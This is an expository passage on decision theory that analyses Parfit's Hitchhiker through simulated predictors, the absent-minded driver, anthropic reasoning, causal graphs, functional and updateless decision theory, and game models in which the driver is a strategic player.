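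The model can also represent a driver who makes mistakes if the driver simulates the hitchhiker only some of the time and otherwise decides at random. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024; CDT is causal decision theory) describes a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin to determine whether to simulate the agent or fill the opaque box at random. Similarly, a 99% accurate driver could simulate the hitchhiker in 98% of encounters and toss a coin in the rest to decide whether to rescue her. Her chance of rescue is then 0.98x + 0.01, which is q + (p − q)x with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01.

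Checked state by state, the model passes all four tests. The driver decides before the real payment, his decision varies with what the agent would do, and in the real town she can refuse and would gain 1,000 by refusing. But she doesn't know that she is in the real town, so whether refusing looks better to her depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is the copy.

### The absent-minded driver

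Economists had already studied an agent who cannot tell two points in the same decision problem apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a motorist planning his drive home from a bar. To get home, which is worth 4, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded, so he can't tell which exit he has reached. This is an extreme form of imperfect recall, in which an agent loses information he had earlier.

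If he continues past each exit with probability x, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + x², or x(4 − 3x). This is the simulated hitchhiker's problem with V = 4 and c = 3. Taking the first exit corresponds to refusing in the simulation, taking the second to paying in the simulation and then refusing in the real town, and driving past both to paying twice. The best policy continues with probability 2/3 at each exit and earns 4/3 on average, whereas always continuing earns 1. Randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the same observation can recur within one history. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this and credit the result to John Isbell's 1957 work.

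Their paradox arises when the motorist reconsiders on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has planned to continue. On reaching an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so his expected payoff is 2 if he leaves and 1 if he continues. He always knew that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to change his plan.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he keeps that belief and picks a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, he would choose 1/3. The only plan he wouldn't revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

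Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another kind of review, in which the driver changes only his present choice and assumes he will follow the plan if he faces the choice again. With the original plan of two-thirds, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to deviate, and they prove that an optimal plan always passes this kind of review. They nevertheless found both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid.

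In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. They accept that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road, but find no inconsistency between them. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they restate their conclusion that the decision that is best when planning is also best when acting.

Milano and Perea (2023) continue the dispute in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. Their motorist updates on the fact that he has not already left the highway, and they find that he should continue with probability about 0.53. Maximising x(4 − 3x)/(1 + x), where x is the probability of continuing, gives the same figure. They argue that only this answer protects him from a series of bets that would guarantee a loss. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar before he sets out, is about 1.28, slightly less than the 4/3 from continuing with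 probability 2/3.

These disagreements matter for the hitchhiker only when the ride is worth little more than its price. Under the rules that give 4/9 and 0.53 for the motorist, the hitchhiker should always pay once V is at least 3c. Under the rule that holds her other choice fixed, she should always pay once V is at least 2c. At the usual stakes V is 1,000c, so she should always pay under all three rules.

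### Deciding from town

Cooper and colleagues first apply this kind of reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks she has an even chance of being the predictor's simulation, one-boxing has a causal benefit, because a simulated agent who one-boxes makes the predictor fill the real box. Her expected gain is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. Scott Aaronson, among others, had already suggested that someone facing the predictor should consider that she might be the simulation.

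A hitchhiker who expects to pay can reason in the same way. Her policy visits each town once, so she gives each a probability of one half. If she is the copy, paying gets the real hitchhiker a ride for which she will then pay, worth V − c. If she is the real hitchhiker, paying just costs her c. She therefore pays when

½(V − c) > ½c, or V > 2c.

At the usual stakes, paying is worth 499,000 more to her than refusing. The figure is 500 lower than in Newcomb's problem because she has to pay for the ride that the copy secures.

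Ex ante, always paying beats always refusing whenever V exceeds c, but the causal reasoner rejects always paying when V is between c and 2c. This is because she considers changing only one choice in town while holding the other fixed, whereas switching policies changes what both the copy and the real hitchhiker do. If V is 1,500, paying gains 500 if she is the copy and loses 1,000 if she is real, so she prefers to refuse.

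At V = 1,500 the best policy is to pay with probability 3/4, so she is right not to settle on always paying. If she expects to follow that policy, she should expect one visit to the simulated town and 0.75 visits to the real one, so the probability that she is the copy is 4/7. Paying gains 750 in the simulation and loses 1,000 in the real town. Since 4/7 of 750 equals 3/7 of 1,000, she is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the policy. The absent-minded driver's problem also lies in this range, since 4 is between 3 and 6.

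For any x, weighting the gain from paying in each town by the expected number of visits gives

1 × (V − cx) − x × c = V − 2cx,

which is the slope of J. The first part is the rescue term that the ordinary policy-gradient estimator leaves out in the policy-dependent model. A causal reasoner includes it here because she might be the copy, whose choice does cause the rescue.

This also makes refusing unstable. A hitchhiker who expects to refuse knows that a perfect driver never brings her to the real town, so she should be certain that she is the copy. Paying would then get her a ride worth V, so she should pay. At the usual stakes, always paying is the only ratifiable policy in the simulation model, whereas refusing was the only strongly ratifiable choice in town in the Newcomb-like decision process.

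These calculations use a rule called generalised thirding, which makes the probability of being in a state proportional to the expected number of visits to it. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of earlier wakings. Thirders say she should give the single-waking outcome a probability of one third, because only one waking in three occurs under that outcome. Halvers say one half, because she always knew she would wake at least once.

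A halver first assigns probabilities to whole histories, then divides each history's probability among its visits. If a causal reasoner did this at V = 1,500, she would settle on paying with a probability of about 0.81, which is worth 558.4 ex ante instead of 562.5. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a bet that exploits a halver. She is equally likely to face one decision or two, and at each decision she can bet that she is in the history with only one. She wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. She always accepts, but because she can lose twice and win only once, she loses 45 cents on average.

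Halving works better with evidential reasoning. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates a result that any ex ante optimal policy is also acceptable to an evidential reasoner who uses a version of halving. In the hitchhiker's case, such a reasoner treats her choice of x as determining what both the copy and the real hitchhiker do. She then gives the possible histories the same weights as they have ex ante, and maximises x(V − cx) directly.

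### How far causal reasoning gets

The hitchhiker is one case of a general result in Taylor (2016), *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, here means the same weighting by expected visits. In the environments Taylor considers, the agent chooses from the current observation alone. They include the absent-minded driver's problem and, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, Newcomb's problem with opaque or transparent boxes.

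The proof starts with a small change to the policy that makes one action slightly more likely and another slightly less likely after some observation. The change in ex ante value depends on how much better the first action is than the second in each state where the agent might make that observation, weighted by the expected number of visits to that state. The same weights determine how likely a causal reasoner thinks she is to be in each state. If she preferred to switch actions, a small shift in that direction would raise the policy's ex ante value, so the policy could not have been optimal.

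The converse is false. Suppose the driver who samples three choices and goes with the majority gets his samples by running three copies of the hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who expects to refuse should think she is one of the copies. But if the other two refuse, paying changes nothing, so she has no causal reason to pay. Always refusing is therefore acceptable to her, even though it is the worst policy. Taylor compares this to cooperative games, where an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players.

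With that driver, a causal reasoner rejects always paying, even at the usual stakes. If a single copy refused, the other two would outvote her, but a real hitchhiker who refused would save 1,000. Her best policy is therefore to refuse about once in 6,000 times. If the stakes are in dollars, this earns her about eight cents more than always paying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer gave an exact version of the condition in 2022. A policy is acceptable to a causal reasoner who uses generalised thirding if and only if shifting the policy slightly towards any action has no positive first-order effect on its ex ante value. Tewolde and colleagues point out that gradient methods can therefore search for acceptable policies. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even when every decision comes with the same observation, so probably no efficient method always finds it. The hitchhiker problem doesn't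 show this difficulty because it has only one variable, x, but a larger memoryless POMDP could.

Cooper and colleagues ask which predictors a modeller can represent with copies. If the predictor's response depends only on a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's action, it must be a polynomial in her action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. A rescue probability of q + (p − q)x needs only one copy, and the majority rule needs three. No fixed number of copies reproduces a rescue probability of √(0.1 + 0.8x) exactly, but the modeller can approximate it as closely as desired by using enough copies. Such an approximation is possible for any response that changes continuously with the policy.

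Treating the prediction as a simulated copy fails for some predictors with sharp cut-offs. Cooper and colleagues prove that when a predictor's response can jump, there is a problem with only one optimal policy, which no causal reasoner would accept under any reasonable rule for locating herself. A reasonable rule must take seriously the possibility that she is an exact copy, whenever such a copy might exist, and give no probability to states that cannot occur.

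The copies must also randomise independently. If the driver instead gives the copy the same random numbers that the real hitchhiker will use, their choices always match. A policy is then worth x(V − c), so always paying is best whenever V exceeds c. A causal reasoner in town still treats the other choice as fixed, so she rejects always paying when V is less than 2c, even though it is the best policy when V is between c and 2c.

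### When simulating is the driver's choice

So far, the driver has run his simulation automatically. Tewolde and colleagues mention agents that simulate another agent to check whether it will be trustworthy later, an idea they take from 2023 work by Vojtěch Kovařík and others. The real agent generally lacks the information its simulated counterpart had, so imperfect recall is a natural way to model the pair.

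A small game shows what the option to simulate can achieve. Giving the hitchhiker a ride costs the driver 500. Simulating her costs him 5 and shows him exactly what she will do. He can leave her, take her without simulating her, or simulate her and take her only if she will pay. She commits to paying or not paying before he decides, without knowing whether he will simulate her.

If simulation were impossible, she would refuse to pay and he would leave her. With simulation, the game has an equilibrium in which she refuses 1% of the time and he checks only once in 1,000 encounters. Taking her without checking earns him 0.99 × 1,000 − 500 = 490 on average, and checking earns him the same, 0.99 × 500 − 5 = 490. Paying gives her 999,000. Refusing gives her the same on average, because 99.9% of the time he doesn't check and she gets a ride worth 1,000,000.

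An occasional check is therefore enough to make most rides possible. But the old outcome is still an equilibrium, because a driver who is sure that the hitchhiker will refuse to pay has no reason to spend 5 on checking. The game also leaves out the hardest part of Parfit's story, since the hitchhiker fixes her choice at the start and never reconsiders in town.

### Drivers who make no copy

Probably the most serious objection to using the simulation model for the original dilemma is that a driver can predict the hitchhiker's choice without simulating her. Parfit's stranger looks and listens. Another driver might study the hitchhiker's reasoning and prove that she will pay, without running it. Neither method creates a simulated hitchhiker who thinks she is in town beside a cash machine. If the hitchhiker knows how her driver works, she can therefore be sure that she is not a simulation, and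 the causal argument for paying no longer applies.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the driver may not need to literally simulate the agent. On one view, whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how it behaves. If the driver's prediction always matches the agent's action, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself. But a correct forecast written on a piece of paper also matches her action, and it is hard to see what it would mean for her to suspect that she is the piece of paper.

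They also offer a rule that needs no copies. It weights each part of the world that depends on her policy according to how strongly that part responds. Suppose she expects to pay and the driver is 99% accurate. One permitted set of weights gives her a probability of about 0.5025 of being the driver's prediction. If she is the prediction, paying raises her chance of rescue from 0.01 to 0.99, which is worth 979,020. Otherwise, paying costs her 1,000. She therefore pays. They prove that ex ante optimal policies are always acceptable under this rule if the responses are smooth.

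But infinitely many sets of weights make the same policies acceptable, even when the copies are literal. A modeller can add a copy whose choice the driver ignores, which makes the hitchhiker more likely to be a copy but leaves the acceptable policies unchanged. The probabilities therefore look more like a way of accounting for the driver's response than an estimate of whether the hitchhiker is a copy.

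The rule also does not depend on how the prediction was made. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if a Newcomb predictor relied on the agent's DNA, a causal reasoner who could bind herself at any time after birth would still choose to two-box. Their rule can support one-boxing even then, because it requires only that her policy and the prediction be dependent, and this dependence may be purely evidential. A causal decision theorist could fairly object that this brings in evidential reasoning through the agent's beliefs.

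Literal copies also raise a problem about motives, because a purely selfish copy gains nothing by paying. The simulation ends whatever she does. The calculation from town assumes that she cares about the real hitchhiker's rescue. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation, also from Isbell, that makes this assumption easier to accept. It treats the decision maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on common instructions at different moments. The copy and the hitchhiker would then be two members of the same organisation.

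That interpretation suits programs better than people. If the hitchhiker is a program, a driver who has its source code can run it as often as he likes, and its designer can give every instance the same goal. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI and team agents should judge their actions by the effect on ex ante utility, even if each can control only one decision at a time. An agent designed this way can compare values of x(V − cx) without any belief about whether it is the copy.

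For a human driver who makes no copy, a different account of the link between decision and prediction may fit better. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent in the simulation model influences either the prediction or her physical act, but never both. They contrast this with theories on which a single decision influences both, which would let the real hitchhiker's choice influence the prediction of a driver who only read her face.

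## The driver's judgement and the payment as products of one decision procedure

For one decision to influence both the driver's judgement and the payment, the driver would not need to simulate the hitchhiker. The hitchhiker already has a way of reasoning about paying while she is in the desert. The driver may detect signs of this reasoning there, and the same reasoning later determines whether the hitchhiker goes to the cash machine. Several theorists think standard models leave out this common source, so they add it to a causal graph. They disagree about which part of the graph a rational agent should imagine changing.

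### Seeing a variable and setting it

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Suppose a traveller's plan influences her expression, and her expression influences the driver's decision. Half of all travellers plan to pay. Of these, 90% look calm, as do 10% of the rest, and the driver gives a ride to anyone who looks calm. A bystander who sees a calm traveller should be 90% confident that she plans to pay. But if he has just given her a pill that makes everyone look calm, his confidence should stay at 50%, even though the driver will now give her a ride.

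Giving her the pill is an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes as do(calm). He calculates its effects by deleting every arrow into "calm", fixing its value, and recomputing only the variables downstream. Conditioning on "calm" keeps all the arrows and updates everything correlated with it, including its causes. So P(plans to pay | calm) is 0.9, while P(plans to pay | do(calm)) is 0.5.

### Three graphs for one payment

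In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver's judgement determines whether the hitchhiker is rescued, and the rescue and the payment together determine her payoff. She can pay only if she reaches town. The decision theories differ in which nodes they put upstream of the judgement and the payment, and in how they modify the graph. These are the values she would calculate in town if the driver is 99% accurate.

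| Theory | Source of judgement and payment | Operation on the graph | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | judgement ← disposition → payment | Set the payment and cut its arrow from the disposition | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Evidential | judgement ← disposition → payment | Condition on the payment and keep every arrow | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Functional | judgement ← output of procedure → payment | Set the output | 989,010 | 10,000 |

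When a hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory evaluates paying, she removes the only path from the payment back to the judgement. If she follows evidential decision theory instead, she keeps that path, so paying is still evidence that she has a payer's disposition and that the driver judged her favourably. But a favourable judgement benefits her only through the rescue, which she has already observed.

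The evidential hitchhiker would choose differently if she had to decide without knowing where she was. Suppose the driver blindfolds every traveller, gives her a slip authorising payment if she is in town, and predicts with the same accuracy whether she will sign it. Signing is then worth 989,010 to her and not signing is worth 10,000, so she should be willing to give up to 979,010 to keep the blindfold on. The causal hitchhiker does not sign with or without the blindfold.

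Yudkowsky and Soares base functional decision theory on what they call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on its output, even if neither affects the other. For example, if one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another on the far side of the world will show the same. A shared colour creates no such dependence, because repainting one calculator would not change the other's colour. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

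The functional agent chooses the action a with the highest

E(U | do(F(x) = a)),

where F(x) is the output of her decision procedure when she observes x. What she sees tells her which output to set. In town, the hitchhiker sets the output for the observation "town", and both the driver's judgement and her own conduct change with it. When she imagines refusing, she therefore imagines that she is probably still in the desert.

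Yudkowsky and Soares work through this calculation for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the agent would take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, one-boxing on seeing a full one is worth 990,010 and two-boxing is worth 11,000. Both figures are 1,000 more than the hitchhiker's, as the match between the two problems requires. Their printed formula for this case conditions on having seen a full box, but their calculation allows the box to be empty. If the calculation also assumed a full box, two-boxing would come out ahead by 1,000.

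### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

An evidential hitchhiker could try to avoid refusal by treating her whole policy as evidence before she reaches town. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two evidential theories for agents who alternate between acting and observing. In both, a hidden state may influence both the agent's actions and her observations. Under the action-evidential theory, she predicts her next observation from the past and the action she is about to take. Under the policy-evidential theory, she also conditions on what she would do later.

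Suppose the hitchhiker can either hail the car or walk to a well, an option worth 300,000 to her. She is equally likely to have a payer's or a refuser's disposition, and hailing is no evidence of which. In town, people with a payer's disposition pay 90% of the time, and people with a refuser's disposition pay 10% of the time. The driver rescues 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. The hitchhiker expects to refuse to pay in town.

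Under the action-evidential theory, her chance of rescue is 0.5, so hailing is worth 500,000 and she hails. Under the policy-evidential theory, she takes her future refusal into account. In this population, 5.4% of those who hail reach town and refuse, and the driver leaves 50% behind. Her chance of rescue is therefore 0.054/0.554, or about 0.097. Hailing is then worth about 97,000, so she walks instead.

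The causal hitchhiker hails, because setting her own actions gives her no information about her disposition. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether a causal agent intervenes on the next action or on the whole policy, so they find two sequential versions of evidential decision theory but only one of causal decision theory.

In the desert, the policy-evidential hitchhiker finds a policy of hailing and then paying much better. It gives her a 0.446/0.946 chance of rescue and is worth about 471,000, but the theory does not let her adopt it. Everitt and colleagues require a time-consistent policy, in which each action is best given the history that led to it. They argue that an agent usually could not make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained, because that action would rarely be best once it was raining. The hitchhiker's plan to pay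 fails in the same way, because refusing is better by 1,000 once she is in town.

The ratio 0.446/0.946 also shows a limitation of the definition, which conditions on all histories consistent with a policy. A journey that ends in the desert is consistent with both paying and refusing. Suppose instead that every traveller has a rule about whether to pay in town before the driver arrives, in the same 90% and 10% proportions. Then 89.2% of those with a rule to pay get a ride, compared with 10.8% of those with a rule to refuse. Calculating these figures requires a variable for the rule itself.

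### Where the driver's arrow starts

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add this variable. A mechanised causal graph has a second node for each ordinary variable, representing the mechanism that sets it. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does after each observation. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. For the hitchhiker, this gives two paths:

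rule for town → driver's method → judgement → rescue

rule for town → payment ← rescue

If the arrow into the driver's judgement started at the payment, the graph would contain a loop, which a causal graph cannot have. The payment would influence the judgement, which would influence the rescue, which would influence the payment. Starting the arrow at the rule avoids this, because the hitchhiker has a rule for what to do in town whether or not she gets there.

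MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to separate two questions about a decision theory. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes on a logical variable such as the output of her program. The second is whether she is updateful, choosing an action given what she has observed, or updateless, choosing a decision rule without conditioning on her observations. Combining the answers gives six theories. With transparent boxes, the three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes and the three updateless ones recommend taking one. In the hitchhiker's case, the updateful theories therefore recommend refusing to pay and the updateless ones recommend paying.

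An updateless agent must choose a rule and evaluate it without conditioning on being in town. If the hitchhiker chooses a rule but still conditions on being in town, paying is again worth 999,000 and refusing is worth 1,000,000.

On this account, functional decision theory combines updatelessness with a logical notion of causation. If the driver reads the hitchhiker's face or scans her brain, the hitchhiker needs only updatelessness to conclude that she should pay. Her decision rule is then a physical fact about her that influences the driver through ordinary causation, so she should pay under an updateless causal theory.

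The logical part matters if the driver's information comes from a source other than the hitchhiker herself. Suppose the hitchhiker is a program and the driver studied another copy of her source code last year. Physically changing her own rule now would not change what he concluded, so an updateless causal agent refuses to pay. A functional agent imagines the code giving a different answer wherever anyone runs or analyses it, so she pays. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction using a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code.

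The theories also need different evidence. An updateless causal agent could learn what it needs from an experiment that gives travellers decision rules at random before the driver arrives and records their payoffs. Making random travellers pay after they reach town would show only that payers end up 1,000 poorer. Functional decision theory needs to know the effects of changing a logical variable, and no one yet knows what experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem for the theory. They suggest updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute, since it recommends paying whichever driver the traveller faces and requires only correlations between rules and outcomes.

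### A driver who responds to the agent's decision theory

Sjölander gives the agent's decision theory its own node. In his structural-equation model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent error term, and he treats an agent as one complete set of values for the error terms. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory influences her act and may also influence the prediction.

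Whether the hitchhiker's decision theory influences the prediction depends on what the predictor observes. Her age, sex and education may affect which theory she follows, but teaching her a new theory would not change them. It might change her eye movements, body language and neural activity. A predictor who relies on such signs could stay accurate after she learns the new theory, while one who relies on age and education might not.

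Sjölander ranks decision theories by the average payoff if a policy-maker imposed each on the whole population, perhaps through schooling. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing causal decision theory instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Causal agents do better if Δ is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 at the usual stakes.

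Evidential theory also recommends refusing in town, so the hitchhiker needs to compare theories that recommend paying with theories that recommend refusing. If p is her chance of rescue after learning a theory that recommends paying, and q is her chance after learning one that recommends refusing, the earlier condition for paying, (p − q)V > pc, applies again. If p is 0.99, any difference between p and q above 0.00099 meets this condition. Even a driver who relies almost entirely on age and education may respond to her face enough to produce such a difference.

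An agent can follow a theory without taking this effect into account. A causal agent in Sjölander's model still two-boxes, because she imagines changing her act but not her theory. So does an agent who follows Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, which tells each agent to pick the act with the best outcome for her in particular. The arrow from theory to prediction affects how well these agents do, but they don't consider it when choosing.

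Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone. This assumption could fail if, for example, followers of one theory were harder to read. If it holds, the predictor rewards people for what they do, whatever their reasons. The defence of functional decision theory relies on the same condition.

### The argument from transparent boxes

Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay, but that someone facing two full transparent boxes should take both. The two choices have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at least one of these intuitions is wrong. They suggest that people picture the money when they think about the boxes, and death in the desert when they think about the hitchhiker. Refusing to pay also means betraying the person who saved the hitchhiker's life, whereas taking both boxes only means outwitting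 a predictor. They put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on framing.

The equivalence does not show which intuition to reject. A causal theorist can accept it and conclude that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay. If people want her to pay because they value gratitude or honesty, they may be imagining a hitchhiker who would feel worse after refusing, and the fourth test excludes such a hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need further arguments for paying.

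"Functional Decision Theory" gives three arguments for acting as functional agents do. The first is that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance if they could, and if binding oneself is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had done so. The second is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an evidential agent would pay to be blindfolded. The third is that functional agents get more of what they want, because a good predictor nearly always gives them the ride or the full box. The paper treats this third argument as the most important and as the reason the other two have force.

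One reply to the argument from binding is that signing a contract in the desert helps cause the rescue, while paying in town does not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which a plan maximises expected utility and you are sure you will follow it, but you still should not. He also rejects the claim that an informed decision is always at least as good in expectation as an uninformed one, a result usually credited to I. J. Good. If he is right, the evidential agent's wish for a blindfold does not by itself show that she is irrational.

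### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

If the hitchhiker's decision procedure outputs "pay" when she observes the town, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. But to compare her options using functional decision theory, she must suppose that the procedure outputs "refuse". Philosophers call a supposition about something impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Their formula assumes we already have a graph showing what else would change if the procedure's output changed.

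The driver forecasts the agent's actual procedure, so asking what would happen if she used a different one doesn't help. She would have to imagine the driver responding as if her actual procedure behaved like the substitute, which raises the original question again.

They also point out that mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. The comparison suits a hitchhiker who is still deliberating, since she does not yet know what her procedure will output. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that every decision theory needs to ask what would happen if f(x) were c, even when f is deterministic and f(x) = b, because any agent who compares options must ask this. But the comparison with mathematicians is less helpful once the hitchhiker knows the output. Yudkowsky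 and Soares's agent, for example, is nearly certain that she one-boxes but still has to evaluate two-boxing.

They add that a causal agent in a deterministic world has the same difficulty, because she too imagines actions that she cannot take. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* disputes this. The critic replies that causal theory holds fixed only what does not causally depend on the act, and need not hold fixed initial conditions that would have determined a different act. The critic also finds it much more obscure to ask how other algorithms would behave if a mathematical fact were different.

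The objection seems strongest when the driver has studied old source code. If he instead reads the hitchhiker's face, what he would have seen had her rule been different is an ordinary causal question about her brain. We can answer it with the updateless causal graph without assuming anything mathematically impossible.

### When two procedures count as the same

The functional agent must also decide which other systems are computing her function. The function's inputs include her whole model of the world and everything she sees in town. The driver knows only a little of this, so on a strict reading he never computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser standard. They count calculators of different designs as computing the same sum, and they say that a predictor need only contain an accurate representation of the agent's procedure.

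A driver's accuracy is not enough to justify paying him. A driver who judges entirely by birthplace may have an excellent record, but like the driver who could only tell two groups apart, he does not respond to anyone's reasoning, so a hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory should refuse to pay him. Another driver might imagine himself in her place, find that he would pay, and conclude that she would too. Whether his reasoning is an instance of hers depends on how similar the two must be, which the theory does not specify.

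One test, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Yudkowsky's earlier work, is whether a causal agent would want to bind herself beforehand to pay. It helps with some drivers, since she would want to if the driver read faces but not if he went by birthplace. However, she would also decline if he had studied old source code, because a new contract cannot change his earlier conclusion. The functional agent pays that driver, so the test does not capture subjunctive dependence in general.

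At the usual stakes, the hitchhiker may not need to know precisely whether the driver's judgement depends on her decision procedure. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, in which case her chance of rescue is 99% if she would pay and 1% if she would refuse. Otherwise, her choice makes no difference to her chance of rescue. Paying then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 979,010, or about 9,790, from the first case and an expected cost of at most 990 from the second. But this calculation assumes that the question has an answer she doesn't know. If nothing determines whether two procedures are the same, it is unclear what the 1% is a probability of.

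### Success in the desert and reasons in town

Even if the graph is right and functional agents get more rides, critics deny that this makes paying rational. Schwarz says it is standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill allows that it may sometimes be best to be the type of agent who follows functional decision theory. That would still leave open whether such an agent acts rationally when it pays in town.

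Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the driver does not punish a way of reasoning, since, as Greene also points out, the driver doesn't care why a hitchhiker pays. They contrast this with a predictor who rewards only the followers of a theory that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. That theory's success would be no evidence about what is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they know of no intuitively fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival.

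They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, anyone who does what a copy of a particular functional agent would do is punished. The outcome appears to depend only on behaviour, but that agent always loses, while other agents may not. The critics can also accept that the driver is fair in this sense and still hold that he rewards irrationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal reasoning leads to mistakes when nobody rewards a disposition. In their version of Death in Damascus, where Death's forecast is perfect, the agent can spend $1 on a truly random coin that would give her an even chance of escape. A causal agent who values survival at $1,000,000 still turns the coin down, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so already acts as if her chance of surviving were at least one half. This is a serious problem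 for causal theory, but the hitchhiker's position in town is different. She knows that the driver has rescued her, and she is right that refusing to pay will not undo the rescue.

Following the best policy can cost much more than $1,000. In another of their cases, a blackmailer can send a letter threatening to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. He sends it only if he predicts that she will pay, and he wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. A functional agent who receives the letter refuses, even though she knows the blackmailer has made a mistake and she will now lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

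Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because such agents lose less on average. Critics can see the same case as a reason to separate the best policy from the best act, much as Parfit did with the threat over a coconut. Both sides can agree on every arrow in the causal graph and still disagree about whether the agent should condition on the letter in her hand.

To build an agent that does well for itself, Schwarz would instead keep causal decision theory and make the agent care about other people and its own integrity. He grants that this changes the agent's utilities, and so its decision problem, but says that is the point. A hitchhiker built this way would pay and usually get her ride, but refusing in town would no longer be worth more to her than paying.

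## Whether the driver is a sensor or a player

The decision theories disagree about what the hitchhiker should imagine changing, but they all take the driver's behaviour as given. The POMDP with a commitment device does too, since p and q are fixed before anyone chooses. A driver with interests of his own might not keep to those rates. If he knows that nearly everyone on this road has bound herself to pay, he may stop caring whether a particular hitchhiker looks bound. A game can represent this because it lets him decide how much the signal is worth given how hitchhikers behave, instead of fixing his reaction to it as a POMDP does.

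### What a signal is worth to the driver

Suppose a ride costs the driver 100 in petrol and time, and leaving a hitchhiker behind earns him nothing. If he takes a hitchhiker who has the device, she pays him 1,000 in town and he gains 900. If she doesn't have it, she refuses to pay and he loses 100. He should therefore take anyone who is more than 10% likely to have the device, and he is indifferent at exactly 10%.

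He cannot check for the device directly. He gets a good or bad signal that is right 90% of the time, whether or not she has one. His conclusion should depend on what fraction of hitchhikers have the device.

| Share with the device | Chance she has it after a good signal | Chance after a bad signal | Driver's best response | Resulting p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | Leave everyone | 0 and 0 |
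| 20% | 69.2% | 2.7% | Take her only after a good signal | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 60% | 93.1% | 14.3% | Take everyone | 1 and 1 |

The fixed sensor with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 describes a driver who acts on every signal, which is sensible for this driver only if the share is between about 1.2% and 50%.

The same reasoning applies to a driver who reads dispositions. If 60% of travellers would pay, a profit-seeking driver with a 90% accurate lie detector rescues every traveller, including those who fail the test. Payers and refusers are then rescued at the same rate (p = q), and a payer ends up 1,000 poorer than a refuser even though the detector is still 90% accurate. The rescue rates in the condition (p − q)V > pc therefore depend partly on whom the driver chooses to take.

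### Bagwell's noisy leader

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

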